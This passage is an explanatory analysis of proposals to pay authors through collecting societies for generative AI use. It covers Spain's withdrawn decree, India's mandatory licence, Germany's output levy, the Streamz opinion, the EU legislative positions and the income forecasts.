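A joint refusal may also reduce publishers' risk of losing search traffic, because a search engine loses much more when the whole national press disappears from its results than when one newspaper does. This may have helped the Danish publishers' group reach licensing deals with Google and Microsoft, but OpenAI still refused to negotiate. Pooling rights gives a developer more to lose by refusing a deal, but it has little effect on one that has already copied the articles and believes it needs no permission.

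The threat to withhold everything is also weaker in practice than in the example, because a German society can't normally refuse a licence. If rival publishers agree to block a developer instead, they may break competition law.

A music society's repertoire is harder to avoid than a record company's. A developer can leave out Universal and Sony by training only on Warner's recordings, but GEMA represents most German songwriters, and they write for artists on every label. Suno would have to check who wrote each song to keep GEMA's repertoire out of v6. GEMA's position is much weaker for the American and British songs whose publishers license online rights separately.

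## Should the law route AI payments through societies?

A developer that thinks it can train for free has little reason to buy a licence from a collecting society. Several governments have therefore considered laws that would permit large-scale use of works and let societies collect the money. Proposals from Spain, India and Germany differ mainly in what developers would pay for and whether an author could refuse.

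| | Spain's draft (2024) | India's proposal (2025) | German plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers would pay for | Training, if they took a licence | Earning money from a model trained on protected works | Generating content in the EU that competes with human works |
| Could an author refuse? | Yes, by opting out | No | Yes, but without a share of the money |
| Who would collect | Existing societies | One new body | Existing societies |
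| Status | Withdrawn in January 2025 | Government working paper | Submitted to the European Commission |

### Why Spanish authors opposed a collective licence

In November 2024 Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree on extended collective licences for training general-purpose AI models. The licences would have covered non-members' works too, unless the authors opted out, but developers would not have had to take a licence.

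Groups of writers, translators and illustrators opposed the draft. They wanted developers to ask before using a work, and they objected that silence would count as consent. An illustrator who had never joined a society might not hear about a licence in time to refuse it. The groups also expected the payments to be small. The ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

The draft also fitted badly with the text and data mining exception. If the exception covers training, a developer needs a licence only for works whose owners have opted out. Many of those owners don't want their works in a model at all, so they would be the most likely to object to a society licensing those works.

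### India's single licence

A December 2025 working paper from India's industry department went much further. It proposed a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and no author could refuse. Once a developer earned money from its model, it would owe a share of its revenue to a single non-profit body formed by the existing societies. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. Authors outside the societies could also claim payment if they registered their works.

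A developer would pay one bill without negotiating, and an unknown author would have the same claim to payment as a large publisher. But the paper proposes basing the royalty on worldwide revenue, and the total owed would grow quickly if other countries did the same. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and preferred an exception with opt-outs.

### Germany would charge for outputs

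The German government made its proposal in reply to the European Commission's copyright consultation. According to *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), providers such as Suno, Udio and Google would pay when their systems generate music that competes with human works. Collecting societies would pass the money on, but only to rights holders who let developers train on their works for free. Rights holders who opted out could still negotiate their own licences, as Warner and Universal have done.

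The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had outlined the idea on 9 November. KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026) reports that she wanted the payment to depend on where the AI generates content, whether or not anyone can recognise a work in it. She reasoned that EU law applies to content generated in the EU, wherever the developer trained the model.

GEMA would then no longer have to prove that Suno's model contained particular songs, or sue in a German court over training done in the United States. Suno would pay even when a generated pop song resembles no existing one, a case in which GEMA has no clear claim today.

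The government also wants providers to prove that they comply with EU copyright law, and wants authors to be able to check whether developers have respected their opt-outs. It acknowledges that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available in Europe.

The reports on the plan do not give a rate. It is also unclear which outputs compete with human works. KIberblick points out that an advertising text or a picture plausibly does, but that nobody knows whether computer code would count.

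The plan suits the societies, which would manage a large new source of income and deduct their costs from it. Robert Staats of VG WORT had described a similar right in November 2025, as his personal opinion. GEMA told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that any payment model should cover output. According to heise online's *Countries Want Royalties for AI*, the German states also want their planned treaty on digital media to include a statutory claim to payment when AI uses protected works.

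### What would the payment be for?

Copyright doesn't protect ideas or styles. If a generated song takes only ideas or styles from existing music, a law that requires payment for it needs a justification other than copyright.

Senftleben, a copyright professor in Amsterdam, makes three suggestions in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (2026). The first is an old proposal to charge for the use of public domain works and give the money to living authors. On this view, AI systems extract styles and ideas from all of human culture, and today's authors and performers keep that culture going.

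Another option is a new right that would entitle authors to payment, without letting them forbid anything, whenever a prompt activates what a model has learned from human works. Because the right is based on what the model has learned, it explains why developers should pay even if the model has memorised nothing.

The last relies on the three-step test, under which an exception must not unreasonably prejudice authors. Senftleben argues that competition from AI output may cause such prejudice, and that a fair payment could reduce the harm to an acceptable level. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned this way in 1999 about a library service that sent copies of articles. But Advocate General Szpunar has since concluded, in his opinion on Google's chatbot, that training passes the three-step test under the present exception. If the EU's Court of Justice agrees, lawmakers could still introduce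 a payment, but it would be harder to argue that international law requires one.

Senftleben would charge for outputs that would be original enough for copyright if a human had made them. A poem would usually pass this test, and a list of postcodes would not. No one could check billions of outputs one by one, so a society would have to estimate the share of each service's output that would pass, roughly as GEMA does with the share of music on the radio.

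EU law protects computer programs, so a good deal of generated code would meet the test. Providers of coding assistants would then owe money, but programmers have no collecting society comparable to GEMA to distribute it.

### What the *Streamz* opinion accepts

Paying authors only through a society raises legal questions. Szpunar addressed them on 19 November 2026 in *Streamz and Others*, a case about a Belgian law of 2022. The law lets authors and performers claim money directly from streaming and video-sharing services, even after they have assigned their exclusive rights to a producer. They cannot give up or transfer this claim, and only a collecting society can exercise it. The Belgian streaming service Streamz challenged the law, as did subsidiaries of Google, Spotify, Meta and the three major record companies.

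Szpunar accepts the basic design. According to Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he thinks that a state may separate the right to authorise a use from the right to receive money for it, and may require authors to claim that money through societies. He attaches several conditions:

- Authors and performers must still be able to allow the use free of charge.
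- A sharing platform owes nothing for content it has no permission to show, since it has to block that content anyway.
- The service must not pay twice for the same use, for instance to both the producer and the society.
- The total must be appropriate and proportionate.

Szpunar objects to the Belgian rules' effect on licences that cover several countries. A streaming service can now get the rights for many member states from one society. If Belgium adds a separate claim to payment that only a society can collect, such a licence becomes less attractive and the EU's internal market may fragment. He considers the rules contrary to the freedom to provide services to the extent that they prevent such licences from covering online uses in Belgium.

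The Court has yet to rule, and the case concerns streaming, where a service uses protected songs and needs permission for them. The German plan would charge for outputs that may contain no protected part of any song. The opinion therefore supports collection through societies, but doesn't establish that any payment is due for such outputs.

### Would the German plan pass the same test?

Szpunar's objection about cross-border licences applies mainly to a country that acts alone. Senftleben thinks member states are free to legislate on AI output because the EU has not yet done so. But if only Germany charged for outputs, a developer with a Europe-wide licence would have to pay separately there. An EU law could create the same claim to payment in every member state and let one society collect for several countries.

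The condition about free use is easy to meet if authors can waive their share. Some musicians publish under Creative Commons licences and may want no payment, so the law could let them exclude their works from the calculation.

Double payment is harder to avoid. Suppose a music generator earns €100 million in the EU and the law sets the levy at 10%. Half of its training music comes from owners who opted out of the levy and licensed their catalogues directly. If the generator owes the full €10 million, it pays for the direct licences and then pays a levy on the same outputs. Reducing the levy in proportion would avoid this:

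€100 million × 0.10 × 0.5 = €5 million

But then the society has to know what share of the training music came from direct licences. The German plan removes the need to prove that a developer used a particular song, but it still requires reliable records of the whole dataset.

### Where the EU review stands

The Commission has closed its consultation but not yet published a draft. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), the Commission is expected to present an AI strategy for the cultural sector in the first quarter of 2027. KIberblick reports that the Commission's work programme includes a legislative package touching on copyright, planned for the second quarter.

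Authors would probably wait years for any money. The Commission proposed the last copyright directive in September 2016, and member states had until June 2021 to apply it. At the same pace, a proposal in spring 2027 would take effect in early 2032.

Support among governments has grown during 2026. Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI* describes a May debate among culture ministers that Germany, Spain and six other countries had requested. By 20 November, 15 states, including Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands, were asking the Commission for a bill as soon as possible to strengthen copyright, according to *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (Schlinger, 2026).

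Thirteen countries made a more specific request on 3 December, asking the Commission to consider a statutory right to payment when someone uses creators' works to develop AI, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026). Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that Germany led this initiative too.

A qualified majority in the Council requires at least fifteen states representing 65% of the EU's population. But a government that asks for a bill may still vote against the one it gets. The two requests also show that fewer countries have committed to a payment right than to legislation in general.

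The European Parliament wants AI developers to pay rights holders, preferably through licensing. In a resolution passed on 10 March 2026 with 460 votes in favour, it called for a licensing market that restores rights holders' bargaining power and rejected a global licence that would let developers train in return for a flat-rate payment. SpaceDaily's *EU lawmakers want AI to pay for using copyrighted work* (2026) reported in January that the legal affairs committee had also demanded that news media keep the right to refuse the use of their content for training.

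This differs from the advice in a report the Parliament released in December 2025. According to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Report Endorses Compulsory Copyright Licensing for AI Training* (2025), that report described a compulsory licence as the most workable "welfare-superior" model. The German plan falls between the two, because authors could still opt out and negotiate.

The societies have also tried to agree on a common position. In June 2026 CISAC adopted the Paris Commitment, which JASRAC describes as an international guideline on generative AI. It may help societies ask governments for similar laws, but it can't require developers to pay.

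### How much income could authors lose?

The societies' case for a new payment depends partly on two forecasts from 2024 that they paid for. The consultancy Goldmedia combined the survey of members with market data and expert interviews to produce GEMA and SACEM's forecast of a 27% loss in 2028. It expected losses in Germany and France to total €2.7 billion over the years up to 2028.

In December 2024, CISAC published a worldwide study in which the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated how far AI-generated works would replace human ones if the law stayed the same. The firm projected that 24% of music creators' income and 21% of audiovisual creators' income would be at risk by 2028, with a combined loss of €22 billion over five years.

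Income has not fallen since then. Excluding the American body that CISAC counted for the first time, societies worldwide collected about 5.6% more in 2025 than in 2024. GEMA's income rose from about €1.28 billion in 2023 to €1.34 billion in 2025, an increase of around 5% in two years, hardly more than inflation.

These figures don't refute the forecasts, which compare 2028 with a world without competition from AI and expect the largest losses towards the end. As a rough illustration, suppose that societies' worldwide income would otherwise keep growing by 5.6% a year, and that all of it is exposed to CISAC's 24% loss:

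€15.5 billion × 1.056³ ≈ €18.3 billion

€18.3 billion × (1 − 0.24) ≈ €13.9 billion

Societies would then collect about as much in 2028 as they did in 2024, so a loss of this size could look like a few years of stagnation. It would be hard to tell how much of it AI had caused.

Production music would give an earlier indication of whether the forecast is right, because CISAC's consultants expected AI to account for about 60% of music libraries' revenue in 2028 but only 20% of streaming revenue. If composers for films and advertising have not lost much work by 2027, the forecast is probably too high. Until then, lawmakers shouldn't use the forecast to set a rate.

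### Certain payment against the right to refuse

The best argument for a compulsory payment is that it reaches people whom developers have no reason to approach. Voluntary licences from societies may not be enough because, as Senftleben points out, societies often don't have files of the works they license, while a record company can hand over its whole catalogue the day after signing.

A society also pays authors directly, rather than through a publisher or record company. An author who sold all rights for a single fee may get nothing from the buyer's AI deal. Senftleben adds that a publisher could try to avoid sharing the income by calling the deal a "data supply contract" rather than a licence. Authors often have a legal right to fair pay, but many don't enforce it because they fear nobody will hire them again. A society can claim the money without exposing any individual author to that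 risk.

India's design would achieve this but would remove the right to refuse. Senftleben discusses a similar option, in which the collective payment replaces individual licences, and concedes that authors who reject AI on principle would have no veto over training. They could still act against outputs that recognisably copy their works.

He also describes a compromise that resembles the German plan. Every member of a society would get a basic payment, but an author could give it up to license individually or to keep a work out of training. The basic payment would also be a useful benchmark. If a songwriter earned less from the publisher's AI deal than the society would have paid, the publisher would need to explain why.

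For most authors, though, the choice would be between a small payment and none. Universal can opt out and sell a licence, but a little-known songwriter who opts out will probably earn nothing from AI, while Suno's output competes with her songs just as much as before. If the levy is meant to compensate authors for that competition, excluding her is hard to justify. The exclusion makes more sense if the levy pays for what the model learned from each author's work.

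She would also have to trust the developer to leave her songs out. Nobody outside the company can reliably check this now, so she might give up the money and still have her songs end up in the training data. The German plan would be much fairer if lawmakers solved this problem before making payment depend on the opt-out.

Some authors' groups want both consent and payment. *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), by Initiative Urheberrecht, an umbrella body of German authors' organisations, calls for an opt-in system in which developers must ask first. This would give authors the most control, but Senftleben warns against pursuing it by declaring that the text and data mining exception does not apply to AI. That exception is the only place where EU lawmakers have confirmed that analysing works as data falls under copyright. Without it, a court might decide that much of training needs no permission.

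### Would a levy shut out small developers?

Opponents say compulsory payments would hold back AI in Europe. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, warns in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) against measures that would stifle development without a matching benefit to creators. Biga argues that mandatory fees at an early stage could even leave creators worse off, because there would be fewer profitable AI companies to pay them later.

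However, Biga's study compares rules for training and expressly excludes outputs, so its figures don't measure the effect of the German plan. It estimates that the EU could gain €1.2 trillion by 2035 with no restrictions on data mining, and that opt-outs would reduce this gain by €258 billion. A levy that rewards authors for not opting out might recover some of that loss. It also wouldn't give every owner a veto, which was Biga's worry about prior consent.

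Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, makes a similar distinction. It fears that detailed licensing duties would leave only a few giant companies able to afford AI training, and wants to keep the exception broad. But it also proposes paying creators fairly when companies earn money from AI, rather than restricting data, which is close to what Germany suggests.

The effect on a small company would depend on the rate and any exemption. At the invented rate of 10%, a start-up with €200,000 in revenue would owe €20,000, which could be hard to pay if it was making a loss. Lawmakers could exempt the first €1 million of every provider's revenue. The start-up would then owe nothing, and the service with €100 million in revenue would still owe €9.9 million if it had no direct licences, only €100,000 less than without the exemption.

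Free models are a harder case because, when people run an open model on their own computers, there may be no revenue to charge and no provider that can count the outputs. Senftleben suggests that users might sometimes have to pay as well. Germany's private copying levy on recording equipment is a possible precedent, but a levy on graphics chips would also fall on people who buy them to play games.

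### Whom would the societies pay?

A levy on outputs that resemble no particular work has no obvious recipient. If societies divided the money according to existing earnings, most of it would go to established repertoire, and members with large catalogues may vote against any other method.

Owners of hits are the most likely to opt out of the scheme, because they can negotiate directly with developers. If the owners of half the repertoire by earnings left and the levy stayed at €10 million, payments to the remaining owners, including little-known authors, would double. If the levy were cut to €5 million so that developers didn't pay twice for the same works, those payments would stay the same.

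Much of the material that language models learn from comes from people who don't belong to a collecting society. India's proposal would let them register and claim payment, but few are likely to register their forum posts for a few cents. A law in Europe would have to specify whether their share goes to the societies' members, to a cultural fund or back to the developers. Giving it to the members would be the simplest to administer, but it would pay them for other people's writing.
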